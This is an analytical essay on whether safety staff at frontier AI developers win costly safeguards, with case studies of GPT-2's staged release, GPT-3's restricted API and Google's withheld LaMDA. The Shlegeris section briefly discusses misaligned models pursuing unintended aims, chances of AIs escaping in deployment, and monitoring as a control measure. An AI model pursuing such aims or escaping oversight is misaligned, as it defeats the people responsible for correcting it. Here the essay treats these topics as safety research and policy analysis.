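# Costly safeguards that internal safety teams got frontier AI developers to adopt

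## The claim that insiders win only cheap safeguards, and how to test it

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Each has an internal safety team, which here means everyone it employs to find and reduce the risks of its own models, whatever department they sit in. The team includes researchers who study how models misbehave, red-teamers who attack a model to expose its weaknesses, engineers who build filters, and policy staff who draft the conditions for release. These employees propose safeguards, which are any measures that lower the risk from a model, from a content filter or tighter computer security to a late release or no release at all.

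Developers have adopted most of their safeguards voluntarily. The United States Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have frontier-model laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, requires developers to publish safety frameworks but lets them write their own. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, found no California rule setting a standard that models must meet before release. This may change, since the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards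 mandatory standards in November.

Safety staff have little law to point to, so they depend on persuasion and whatever leverage they have as employees, and the company's leaders can refuse them. Many people who study AI safety therefore expect them to win only cheap safeguards, meaning ones the developer can adopt without giving up anything its leaders care much about. Some decisions look like exceptions. The earliest is OpenAI's staged release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, and the best documented is Anthropic's activation of a set of protections called ASL-3 in May 2025. Whether they are exceptions depends on how much the developers gave up and how much the employees influenced the decisions.

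### Ten people with little political capital

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, described a concrete version of this expectation in *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025). He imagined a developer in a hurry, whose leaders sometimes talk about AI risk but do not take seriously the danger of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Ten employees do take it seriously. As at many startups, whoever does a piece of work largely decides how to do it, so the ten have some freedom. But they have very little political capital, and they keep their jobs only as long as firing them is more trouble than leaving them alone.

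This limits insiders in two ways. They have to work with few resources; Shlegeris sometimes imagined them having 3% of the company's computing power. Their measures must also require almost nothing of their colleagues, who will soon undo a measure that makes their own jobs harder. The safety team can still run a complex measure if only its own members have to deal with the complexity.

Shlegeris described this scenario alongside several others. In the most careful one, a developer would aim for less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in their first year of deployment, and in an intermediate one, the developer is reasonable but rushed. He thought the ten-person scenario was plausible if one company had a clear lead, and very likely to occur at some company if several were level. In the discussion below the essay, he generally advised worried employees not to leave a company with few safety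 staff, but said this reasoning did not apply to Anthropic, where he expected many people to try to implement reasonable techniques. The essay's claim is therefore narrower than the general claim that insiders win only cheap concessions. A costly safeguard at Anthropic would be evidence against the general claim, but we could learn little from it about ten isolated people at a careless company.

In a separate comment, Shlegeris complained that safety researchers focus far too much on scenarios in which companies accept serious cost and inconvenience. He blamed incentives inside and outside the companies. Employees who accurately describe how little delay their company would tolerate make it look reckless. Outsiders avoid openly discussing measures that involve little cost or inconvenience, partly because they fear lowering expectations and partly because they hope that asking for a lot will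 make companies more willing to grant a smaller request.

Several readers of *Ten people on the inside* thought even its modest picture was too hopeful. Rohin Shah, who manages safety researchers at Google DeepMind, objected that almost no useful safeguard leaves every colleague's workflow unchanged. The exception he could imagine was monitoring a company's internal use of its models after the fact. He also doubted that the team would get 3% of the company's computing power. Ten people out of perhaps a thousand researchers would suggest 1%, and he guessed 0.3%, since such a team needs less computing power than most and its work is less valuable to the company. Other readers pointed out that a company might isolate its teams from one another, or might learn to stop hiring people who worry about misalignment. One commenter was more optimistic about safety measures that also improve the product,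 for instance by catching failures that customers would dislike, because insiders need little influence to get these adopted.

### Better techniques and bigger budgets

Shlegeris later set out the economics behind the claim in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. Safeguards make a model less useful to its developer or delay its release, and the developer will sacrifice only so much usefulness for safety. That amount is its safety budget. Suppose each possible safeguard *i* lowers risk by *rᵢ* and uses up *cᵢ* of a budget *B*. An efficient developer picks the set of safeguards with the largest total *r* whose total *c* is no more than *B*. In practice, it starts with the safeguards that add the most safety per unit of budget.

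Safety can then improve through a better technique, which gives more protection for the same loss of usefulness, or through a larger budget, which means the developer accepts a greater loss. In a hypothetical case, a developer will accept a 5% loss and refuses a filter against dangerous requests because it would cause an 8% loss. If engineers reduce the filter's loss to 4%, the developer adopts it without changing how much usefulness it is willing to give up. If staff instead persuade the leaders to accept a 10% loss, the developer also adopts the filter, but this time its budget has grown. The claim that insiders win only cheap safeguards is about the budget, so it is consistent with the adoption of a safeguard whose loss had already fallen within the budget, however much good that safeguard does.

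Shlegeris distinguished two settings in which the model works well. In the first, a rushed but reasonable developer shares its safety staff's concerns and devotes as many resources to safety as its circumstances allow. In the second, the leaders care less about the risk than the staff do, so the staff have to bargain, for example by letting it be known that valuable employees might quit. This bargaining can be efficient, because employees know which measures are worth asking for and can see whether the company keeps its word. Evidence can also lead a company to devote more resources to safety. Leaders who share their staff's values but think the danger is less likely may be grateful for evidence that they are wrong.

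The model fails when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs. A company that wants to calm employees who haven't thought their opinions through will choose whatever calms them with the least sacrifice. A company facing outside assessors will work on whatever the assessors can defend to their own audience. What the developer adopts then depends on how easy a demand is to understand, who likes it, and whether anyone can check it. A large sacrifice is therefore weak evidence of a large gain in safety, and the size of the sacrifice alone does not determine which requests fail.

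Shlegeris still thinks it reasonably likely that a few people implementing techniques that require little sacrifice from companies will be an important source of risk reduction. But he now puts relatively more weight on pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices.

### The case for influence from inside

Holden Karnofsky, who advises Anthropic on preparing for the risks of advanced AI, gave a much more hopeful account in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2025, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He acknowledged that he is not neutral, since he is married to Anthropic's president and co-founder and has a large financial stake in the company.

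Much of Karnofsky's case is compatible with Shlegeris's. Karnofsky wants Anthropic to invest in making safeguards cheap and practical enough for competitors to copy, and he believes a company can get large safety benefits for a very small "safety tax", the handicap a developer accepts to be cautious. If he is right, winning only cheap safeguards is not as bad as it sounds, but the claim that insiders win only cheap ones still stands.

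Two of Karnofsky's other arguments concern the budget. A company that attracts the best people because it takes safety seriously gains some slack, which it can use for safety work without falling behind. Written commitments can also force a busy company to act. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first issued in 2023, sets the protections its models require according to their capabilities. Karnofsky recalled that soon after the policy was adopted, the security team said it could not comply without more people, and got them. He also credited the policy with getting resources for filters against dangerous requests. In both cases staff obtained something scarce, but the interview includes no figures showing how much.

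Karnofsky also thinks such commitments work best when they are demanding but achievable. He opposed promises that would amount to a company stopping alone while less careful rivals carried on, because he thinks the company would give up its influence for little reduction in risk. So the main defender of insider influence does not expect it to produce a long unilateral pause, at least while competitors continue.

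Neel Nanda, who runs a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of models, described a different source of influence in another interview with 80,000 Hours. Hardly anyone at a large company has the job of looking across the whole organisation for missed opportunities, least of all for safety, and many useful things don't happen even though nobody objects to them. A safety team can make them happen. According to Nanda, the people who decide what goes into a model ask whether a technique solves a problem they care about, how it affects performance, what it costs to run and how hard it is to build in. A filter that reads only the model's text output meets less resistance than a change to the software that serves the model, because many other teams depend on that software.

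Nanda thinks that advisers whom decision-makers trust can have a lot of influence, provided they also say when a fear is exaggerated. He values risk frameworks for creating what he calls "managed crises". When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early warning level for help with cyberattacks, the company became more interested in countermeasures before any harm had occurred. Such influence may be considerable but still cost the company little. Nanda's account is better evidence that insiders influence what companies do than that they persuade companies to accept costly safeguards.

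### What counts as a costly safeguard

A counterexample to the claim needs evidence that the developer adopted the safeguard, that it gave up enough to do so for its leaders to notice, and that it would have done less without argument, evidence or pressure from employees. The sacrifice can take several forms, most of which are hard for outsiders to judge.

| Cost | What the developer gives up | What complicates the reading |
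|---|---|---|
| Delay | Revenue from a finished model while it stays unreleased | Ordinary engineering problems may account for part of the wait |
| Lost lead | Time ahead of rivals | Outsiders seldom know how large the lead was |
| Computing power | Chips that run filters or safety tests instead of training or serving models | The cost falls as engineers improve the technique |
| Refused customers | Sales to people the developer turns away, or whose harmless requests a filter blocks by mistake | A shortage of chips may have limited sales anyway |
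| Staff | Working hours, and employees who leave because of the restrictions | Caution also attracts recruits |
| Reputation | Standing with users who find the product worse or the warnings overblown | Other audiences admire restraint |

Some of these losses can be measured in the same unit. Redwood Research suggests measuring usefulness by how fast a developer progresses towards its goals, so a safeguard might set the developer back as much as a 20% slowdown of all its people and machines would. Money is an easier unit for a delay, as long as one asks what the amount is being compared with.

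A hypothetical developer has annual revenue of $26 billion, or $500 million a week. It has a new model ready that would raise revenue by 10%, or $50 million a week, but it delays the release by four weeks for extra safety work. The delay costs $200 million, enough to pay a safety team of 100 people $1 million each per year for two years. That is less than 0.8% of the company's annual revenue, and a finance department might treat it as an ordinary fluctuation.

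The direct loss may be the smaller part of the total. If some customers sign with a competitor during the delay, taking away $10 million a week for a year, the company loses another $520 million, bringing the total to about 2.8% of annual revenue. If every later model also slips by four weeks, each delay adds a further loss. The delay also shrinks the company's lead, by a quarter if the nearest rival is 16 weeks behind and by four-fifths if it is five weeks behind. Leaders who would accept losing 0.8% of revenue might fight hard against losing four-fifths of their lead. A dollar figure alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a safeguard was a minor concession. It should be reported with the developer's revenue and, where known, its lead over the nearest competitor.

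### When insiders deserve the credit

A developer may adopt even a very expensive safeguard for reasons that have little to do with its safety team. The important measure is the team's counterfactual contribution, which is the difference between what the developer did and what it would have done without the internal advocacy. Nobody can observe this difference directly, but some facts help to estimate it.

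A measure that a safety researcher suggested and defended is a better example of internal advocacy than one that a founder ordered, and some ideas come from outside the company. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he helped develop the idea behind the RSP in 2023 with Paul Christiano and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He was not yet at Anthropic then. When a policy of this kind later forces a costly step, the credit belongs partly to its outside designers, partly to the leaders who adopted it and partly to the employees who ran the tests and insisted on the result.

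It also matters who could have blocked the safeguard. 80,000 Hours' interview with Nanda describes how disagreements in a large company move up until they reach someone senior enough to settle them. If a safety team can impose a measure by itself, the measure probably didn't threaten anyone's plans. A dispute that safety staff won before the chief executive or the board is much stronger evidence about the safety budget. A written policy is harder to judge this way, because the real argument may have happened years earlier, when the cost was hypothetical and it was easy to agree.

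Employees may also get credit for safeguards that leaders already wanted. At a company whose founders share the staff's fears, employees may influence the timing or details of a safeguard but have little effect on whether it is adopted. Such a company resembles Shlegeris's rushed but reasonable developer, and its decision to adopt a costly safeguard is evidence about the founders. Employees can also get too little credit, since leaders sometimes hold their views because a trusted colleague persuaded them long before, and that influence leaves few traces.

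The last thing to check is whether the developer had other reasons to adopt the safeguard. A government, a large customer or fear of a scandal may have pushed it in the same direction as the staff. So may commercial interest, since a developer that is short of chips loses little by restricting access to a model it could not have served widely. When several pressures coincide, it is usually fair to conclude that insiders affected the form of the decision, but it remains unclear whether they affected the decision itself.

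The best evidence would be a case in which leaders planned to go ahead, employees objected, and the plan changed before anyone outside the company had heard of it. A company's general statement that it listened to its safety team is much weaker evidence, and the existence of a safety team is almost no evidence.

### Why the public record misleads

Evidence of this quality is scarce, and the public sees a skewed sample. Developers have good reason to announce their sacrifices, because a reputation for responsibility helps with recruitment, as Karnofsky argued, and may help with regulators and customers. They have no reason to announce that they rejected a safety proposal. They also control most of the information about how much they gave up, and can describe the same delay as a painful sacrifice to one audience and a minor adjustment to another.

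Refusals become public mainly when employees talk, and talking carries risks. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes worries inside the two companies, drawing on more than two dozen unnamed sources. Such anonymous testimony is valuable, but readers cannot tell how senior the sources were or whether they saw the decisions they describe. Californian law protects whistleblowers less than it appears to. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of people it protects. Those who resign often stay quiet too. Shlegeris, who has spoken to many people who left AI companies over a lack of caution, wrote in the discussion of *Ten people on the inside* that most had not directly criticised their former employers.

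All this makes costly safeguards look more common, relative to refusals, than they are. Some successes also go unreported, because an adviser who quietly talks an executive out of a risky launch produces no announcement or leak, and journalists are more likely to cover a quarrel than an agreement. This seems unlikely to offset the silence about refusals, although nobody has the data to confirm that.

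Safety staff who expect a proposal to be refused will often ask for something smaller, or save their influence for a later request, as Shlegeris's ten people would have to. A list of every proposal and its answer would omit the requests that staff never made, and so would make the developers look more willing to accept safety proposals than they are.

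## GPT-2's staged release, 2019

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019, when the company was a small research lab without a product. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the researchers trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had approved of. GPT-2 was essentially an enlarged copy of the company's earlier model, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and data.

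GPT-2 could continue an opening passage in the same style, sometimes coherently for a page or more. On subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. It often did poorly on technical subjects and made odd mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's staff were excited partly because of what GPT-2 implied about later models. Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director when GPT-2 was released, recalled in *Import AI 375* (2024) that they had seen performance improve as the models grew, so they were already thinking about GPT-2's successors.

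OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. People could already do all this by hand, but a model would make it much cheaper.

AI researchers normally published a paper and put the accompanying software online for anyone to download. This lets scientists check and build on one another's work, Toby Shevlane explained in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis that drew on 42 interviews with members of the field. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of GPT-2, but withheld the larger versions, the training code and the dataset.

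### From withholding to staged release

The February announcement gave no timetable for releasing the remaining versions. OpenAI wrote that it was "not releasing the trained model", called this an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. It first used the term "staged release" in a May update, when it published the second-smallest version. Staged release means publishing a model in steps, by size or by group of users, with time between steps to look for harm.

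| 2019 | Version released | Share of full size | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | Published the paper and kept back the larger versions |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Adopted staged release, published samples of the models' output, and offered the larger versions to research partners |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Published a report on the process and a model-sharing contract |
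| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Published a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI first listed the two smallest models as having 117 million and 345 million parameters, and some accounts still use those figures.

When OpenAI released the last version in November, it wrote that it had kept to its "original staged release plan", but that plan dates only from May. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described the May announcement as a revision of the company's earlier position, which fits the wording of the February post better. The change matters for judging how much OpenAI gave up, because it began with an open-ended refusal to publish and ended with a nine-month delay.

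When deciding on the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size, how much human help the models needed, how soon others might publish something similar, what uses people had already found, and how much demand there was for harmless uses. It also judged that many others could already train a model as capable as the one it was releasing. OpenAI was therefore most willing to publish a version once withholding it no longer achieved much.

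### What OpenAI learned between the steps

Four outside institutions studied the models under a contract with OpenAI, which later published the contract without its details so that others could reuse it. Cornell University studied how convincing people found GPT-2's text. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists could use the models. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether GPT-2's text remained detectable after further training on specialised material. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) covers this research and the release as a whole.

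In an early study, the Cornell researchers asked people whether news articles were credible. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected the better GPT-2 samples to imitate how a disinformation campaign might work, so the result probably overstates how convincing the model was without human help.

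In a later Cornell survey, people gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. But a developer that compares each version only with the one before can justify every step in a long series, even when the last model is far more dangerous than the first. The survey also measured how believable readers found the text, whereas much of the original fear was about how cheaply someone could produce large quantities of it.

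Detecting machine-written text turned out to be hard. In August, OpenAI put the accuracy of existing methods in the low-to-mid-90% range and estimated that a practical system might need 99.9% to 99.99%. Its own detector, released in November, recognised about 95% of the full model's text. That rate was too low. If 10,000 of a website's million posts came from a model, a detector that classified 95% of each kind of post correctly would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 of the 990,000 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, only about one in eleven would be.

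The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI also looked for signs of actual misuse, and by November it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but "no strong evidence of misuse". It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

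In August OpenAI had warned that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, might still change its plan to release the full model. It did not specify how much misuse would change the plan. The experiments gave OpenAI better information about several dangers, but none of the results stopped a release.

### Replications

OpenAI acknowledged from the start that other researchers could copy its work. A day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019), a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. He estimated that training GPT-2 in a month would take about 80 graphics processors, which would cost about $50,000 to rent, and that trial and error might double the cost. He expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months. Howard thought the delay would give people time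 to prepare, but that the likeliest attackers, such as governments running disinformation campaigns, could easily afford to train their own model, while many of the people who might build defences could not. He did not know whether OpenAI should release GPT-2.

The estimate was good. Aaron Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published a full-size replication, *OpenGPT-2*, in August, soon after OpenAI released the 774-million version. Two master's students with no experience in language modelling had done much of what OpenAI, in staging the release, had assumed would require specialists. Google gave them free computing worth about $50,000 at commercial prices. OpenAI had probably spent about as much. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated that the original training run cost about $43,000 (quoted in Simon Willison, 2026).

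The Brown team argued that releasing their copy would help people defend themselves, because large language models were the best available tools for recognising text written by similar models. They also thought that withholding one copy would achieve little when so many others could make their own. Once they released it, the public had a model of about the same size and quality as the one OpenAI was withholding, so OpenAI's delay can have prevented very little misuse in its last two months or so. In November, OpenAI explained that it had continued the staged release, even though others had released larger models, to give the AI community a complete example to study.

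Connor Leahy, a student, had tried to replicate GPT-2 earlier in the year. The LessWrong post *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, which collects extracts from his essays, says he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google supplied most of the computing power free, and Leahy's *Addendum* describes a training run of about a week on a machine more powerful than OpenAI's. Leahy announced that he would publish the result on 1 July and invited people to change his mind. Clark and two of the researchers who built GPT-2, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, talked to him for an hour but did not persuade him. Buck Shlegeris, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, persuaded him not to publish. Leahy concluded that researchers should get used to respecting one another's safety concerns before someone built a truly dangerous model, even if GPT-2 was not one.

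Leahy's decision had little direct effect on safety, because his copy was weaker than the smallest version, which OpenAI had already released. One commenter on the post thought the gesture was purely symbolic and suspected that Leahy wanted to feel part of history. Others replied that he had responded to arguments. OpenAI's staff had spent time defending a safety norm to a stranger who had no obligation to follow it.

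Other organizations also followed the norm. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had yet publicly released a full-size version. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided not to release the large version. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of Grover, a similar model they had built to study fake news. AI21 Labs, a startup, published only a small version of its own model.

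In his 2024 retrospective, Clark guessed that fewer people would have replicated GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply published it, because some who did wanted to prove the company wrong. He counted Grover and the Brown model among the resulting replications. His guess is plausible for the Brown team, which opened its paper by noting that OpenAI had not released the largest model.

### Staged release after GPT-2

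A Stanford report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), described the delay as an attempt to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust. OpenAI had chosen its own four partners, but the report proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. When the developer chooses, testers may worry about losing their access if they publish unflattering results.

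Irene Solaiman, first author of the GPT-2 report, returned to staged release in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). She wrote that serious research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. A developer may not have that long. In 2022, Stability AI first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the company's own servers and planned to publish the model later, but someone leaked it 12 days after the first release.

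Falling training costs also shorten the time before others can copy a delayed model. Karpathy calculated in January 2026 that he could train a model slightly better than GPT-2 in about three hours for $73, roughly 600 times less than the original cost. A developer that delays a model therefore has to use the time to prepare people for it, since others will soon be able to build it cheaply. A delay stays effective for longer when a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, because far fewer people could copy it within a year.

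### Policy staff and research leaders

OpenAI's policy staff appear to have had a large part in the decision. Howard wrote at the time that Miles Brundage, lead author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, was "heavily involved". Brundage had joined OpenAI's policy team since that widely read report on how criminals and governments might exploit AI. A Weights & Biases profile, *An Interview With Miles Brundage From OpenAI*, credits him with helping to devise the release strategy. He was the first signatory of the May update that introduced staged release, and MIT Technology Review attributed the August report to the policy team.

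The research leaders were also involved. Of the seven people who signed the February announcement, Clark and Brundage worked on policy. The others included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Dario Amodei, who led much of the research; and Radford and Wu, who had built the model. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, commented on drafts. The idea was already familiar to them. Nearly a year earlier, OpenAI had published a charter stating that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much of its research it published, and the announcement quoted that sentence. The company had also hired Brundage after his report on malicious use, when his views on the subject were well known.

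It is much less clear whether anyone inside OpenAI resisted. Clark's retrospective and OpenAI's own posts mention no opponents. After talking with the company, Leahy wrote that there had been "a lot more internal discussion" than the February post suggested. This may mean that some people disagreed, or only that they were careful. Leahy did not report who took which side, and he had spoken only to people who defended the decision.

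The policy team probably made the most difference to the details of the release. Without specialists such as Clark and Brundage, OpenAI might still have delayed the model, but it would have been less likely to recruit outside partners, draft a sharing contract or write a long public report. It might also have published everything at once, as was usual in the field, but the evidence for this is weak because the leaders had already committed themselves to the principle and no account describes them changing their minds. In Shlegeris's terms, OpenAI in 2019 looks more like a developer that shared its safety staff's concerns than one that had to be pushed.

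### The charge of a publicity stunt

Many researchers did not believe that safety was the real motive. Howard described the reaction of academics who work on language as largely negative, and said a common complaint was that OpenAI was keeping the model secret to make it seem special. Packt Hub collected some of the first responses on Twitter. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, told Clark that OpenAI was spreading fear and obstructing science while ignoring similar work by others. Mark Riedl, who studies AI and storytelling, called the research good but thought withholding the model made it look more impressive, prevented others from checking it, and let OpenAI talk about saving the world. According to Fortune (2025), one AI publication wrote an open letter asking the company to release the model. Defenders included The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language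 Model*, which argued that AI research could not continue sustainably unless researchers considered how people might misuse their models.

OpenAI replied that it was creating a precedent. Clark told MIT Technology Review that if researchers ever built artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, they would need many past examples of how to handle dangerous research, and few existed. The reply is a little convenient, because it means the decision could have been worthwhile even if GPT-2 was harmless. But OpenAI had already called the decision an experiment in its February announcement and compared it with publication debates in biotechnology and computer security, so Clark did not invent this reason after the criticism.

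MIT Technology Review wrote that the decision had "catapulted" OpenAI into the public eye, and the company's first and last announcements both ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. But OpenAI's later actions are harder to explain as a publicity stunt. It had its headlines by the end of February, yet it worked for months on detection research and contracts with universities, and talked with a student by phone for an hour. The charter and Brundage's hiring also came before the announcement. Most likely, OpenAI's staff were sincerely worried and the company also benefited from the attention.

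Later evidence casts more doubt on OpenAI's forecast than on its sincerity. The lack of misuse before November proves little, since people had access only to the smaller versions for most of that time. The years after the full release are a better test. In 2024, Clark wrote that all the misuses OpenAI had listed did occur, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and that they had so far mattered less than he expected. He wrote that the most disruptive use had been filling the internet with low-quality text to make money, which OpenAI had failed to list. He also regretted that the company had made strong claims without enough experiments. For example, it had tested whether people believed fake news articles, but had run no experiment to support its warning about impersonation.

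OpenAI has since distanced itself from the decision. In a 2025 safety post, it treated its concerns about GPT-2 as overblown, as some early critics had. Fortune reported that Brundage, who had left by then, accused the company of rewriting its safety history. When Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to selected partners in 2026, critics again suggested that the caution was really advertising.

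### How much the delay cost

OpenAI gave up almost no revenue by withholding GPT-2, because it had no product that used the model and would otherwise have given it away. In most later cases, the developer delayed something it could have sold. OpenAI restricted access to GPT-3 the following year, and by then it had a product to sell. Withholding GPT-2 may even have protected the company's lead, because rivals had to rebuild the dataset and training code themselves. The Brown team tried several times to contact GPT-2's creators for technical details, without success.

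Staff time was probably the largest expense. Eight people signed the May update, and the policy, safety and language teams all took part in public discussions of the release. If five people had spent half their time on the release for nine months, they would have done just under two years of one person's work, which would cost about $560,000 at $300,000 a year per person. That is more than ten times what it cost to train the model. It would be a noticeable expense for a small laboratory, although much of the work produced research that OpenAI wanted to publish anyway.

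OpenAI's clearest sacrifice was to its reputation. Clark called the release strategy "extremely unpopular". Some people saw it as strange marketing, some as a betrayal of the openness in the company's name, and others as a sign that its young staff did not understand the world they were making claims about. This was a real loss because OpenAI recruited from the same academic community. But the strategy also brought public attention and praise from people who welcomed the experiment, and it may have attracted applicants. Even some sceptics saw a benefit. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had not been particularly useful for a model so easy to copy, but that it might set a precedent.

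A paper led by Amanda Askell, with Brundage as a co-author, helps to explain why OpenAI could afford the experiment. It treats safety as a game between two companies, each of which can be careful or careless. Suppose that a company expects its rival to be careful with probability *p*. It gets *a* if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if only the rival is, and *d* if neither is. Being careful is then worthwhile when

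*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

*b* is usually the term that discourages caution, because a company that is careful alone can lose customers to a careless rival. OpenAI had no GPT-2 customers to lose, so *b* was not much worse than *d*, and OpenAI needed little confidence that others would cooperate before being cautious itself.

The delay therefore counts as a costly safeguard only because of its effect on OpenAI's reputation, and possibly because of the staff time it used. OpenAI lost almost no revenue, computing power or lead over competitors. Policy staff helped change how OpenAI published its research when its leaders were already sympathetic and the company had no sales to protect.

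## Models kept from the public, 2020 to 2023

OpenAI had no customers when it delayed GPT-2. Over the next four years, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each kept a language model from the public when people would have paid to use it, so doing so could cost them money. They could also have had motives other than safety, because a company with a product and a brand has business reasons to be careful.

### GPT-3 behind an interface

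OpenAI eventually let anyone download GPT-2, but it did not do the same with GPT-3, a much larger successor. On 11 June 2020 it launched an application programming interface, or API. A customer's software sends text to OpenAI's servers, which run GPT-3 and return a continuation. The customer never holds a copy of the model, so OpenAI can monitor how people use it and end their access.

In its launch post, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an interface instead of publishing the models. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so expensive to run that only large companies could have made much use of a downloaded copy. OpenAI could also respond to misuse of the interface, whereas nobody can recall a model after publishing it.

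OpenAI's controls on its API were strict for a software service. It opened the API as a private beta, and developers had to apply. Before a customer's application could go live, OpenAI reviewed how risky it was, who would use it and how its makers planned to deal with misuse. The company worried most about applications that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. It suggested limiting length or topic, filtering content and having a person check the output. It promised to cut off anyone who used the model for harassment, spam or radicalisation.

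Whether all this was costly depends on what OpenAI would have done otherwise. Suppose OpenAI would have earned nothing from publishing GPT-3, $10 million a year from an interface open to everyone, and $7 million a year from the restricted interface. The safeguard would then have made OpenAI $7 million a year compared with publication, but cost it $3 million a year compared with an open interface. Only the private beta and the reviews could therefore count as a sacrifice, and the early loss was probably small. The beta was free for two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). By late September, when OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, the API had attracted tens of thousands of applications. A company with such expensive models might have admitted customers slowly even if it had not feared misuse.

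It is hard to credit the interface to safety staff. Co-founder Greg Brockman, Mira Murati and Peter Welinder signed the launch post, but the policy staff who had signed the GPT-2 announcement did not. Their earlier work probably still had some effect, since in the post OpenAI answers a question about how it would handle misuse "given what you've previously said about GPT-2". After publicly warning about a weaker model, the company could not easily sell a stronger one without controls. Safety staff may have shaped the reviews, but the need for revenue is enough to explain the interface.

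About two years later, OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* reported that misuse had often differed from what the company had feared most, and that basic safety research made its models considerably more useful commercially. If so, OpenAI had good commercial reason to do some of this work regardless of its safety budget. The GPT-3 safeguard was useful, but it is weak evidence against the claim that insiders win only safeguards that cost the company little.

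### Google's withheld chatbots

Around 2018 Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube, began building a chatbot as a side project. Google described it as Meena in a 2020 research paper. His team wanted to release it, at least in the limited way OpenAI had released GPT-2. Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on it until 2020. His account comes from a 2023 Wall Street Journal investigation, which Fox Business republished as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

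Noam Shazeer then joined the project. He had helped invent the transformer, the design that modern language models use. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. Shazeer and De Freitas asked Google to let outside researchers use it, and they tried to get it into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users. Later they asked for a public demo. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives would not approve the demo. In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, showed the public two prerecorded conversations with it. When Shazeer and De Freitas prepared to leave, Pichai asked them to stay but did not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character, a chatbot company.

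The best-documented internal advocates were therefore arguing against the safeguard. The people who reviewed the chatbot are anonymous, and Google has said only that the chatbot went through many reviews and that the company barred wider releases "for various reasons over the years". Employees deserve some indirect credit, because Pichai announced the AI principles in 2018, around the time of a staff revolt over Project Maven, a contract to help the US military identify targets in drone footage. But the revolt was about weapons, and academics and other outsiders were also pressing Google to limit how it used AI.

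Google's treatment of its ethics researchers is another reason to doubt that they were powerful enough to block a launch. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, one of the most prominent, said Google had fired her after she refused to retract a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA and complained to colleagues. Google, which was then keeping a chatbot from the public on safety grounds, denied firing her and called the research insufficiently rigorous.

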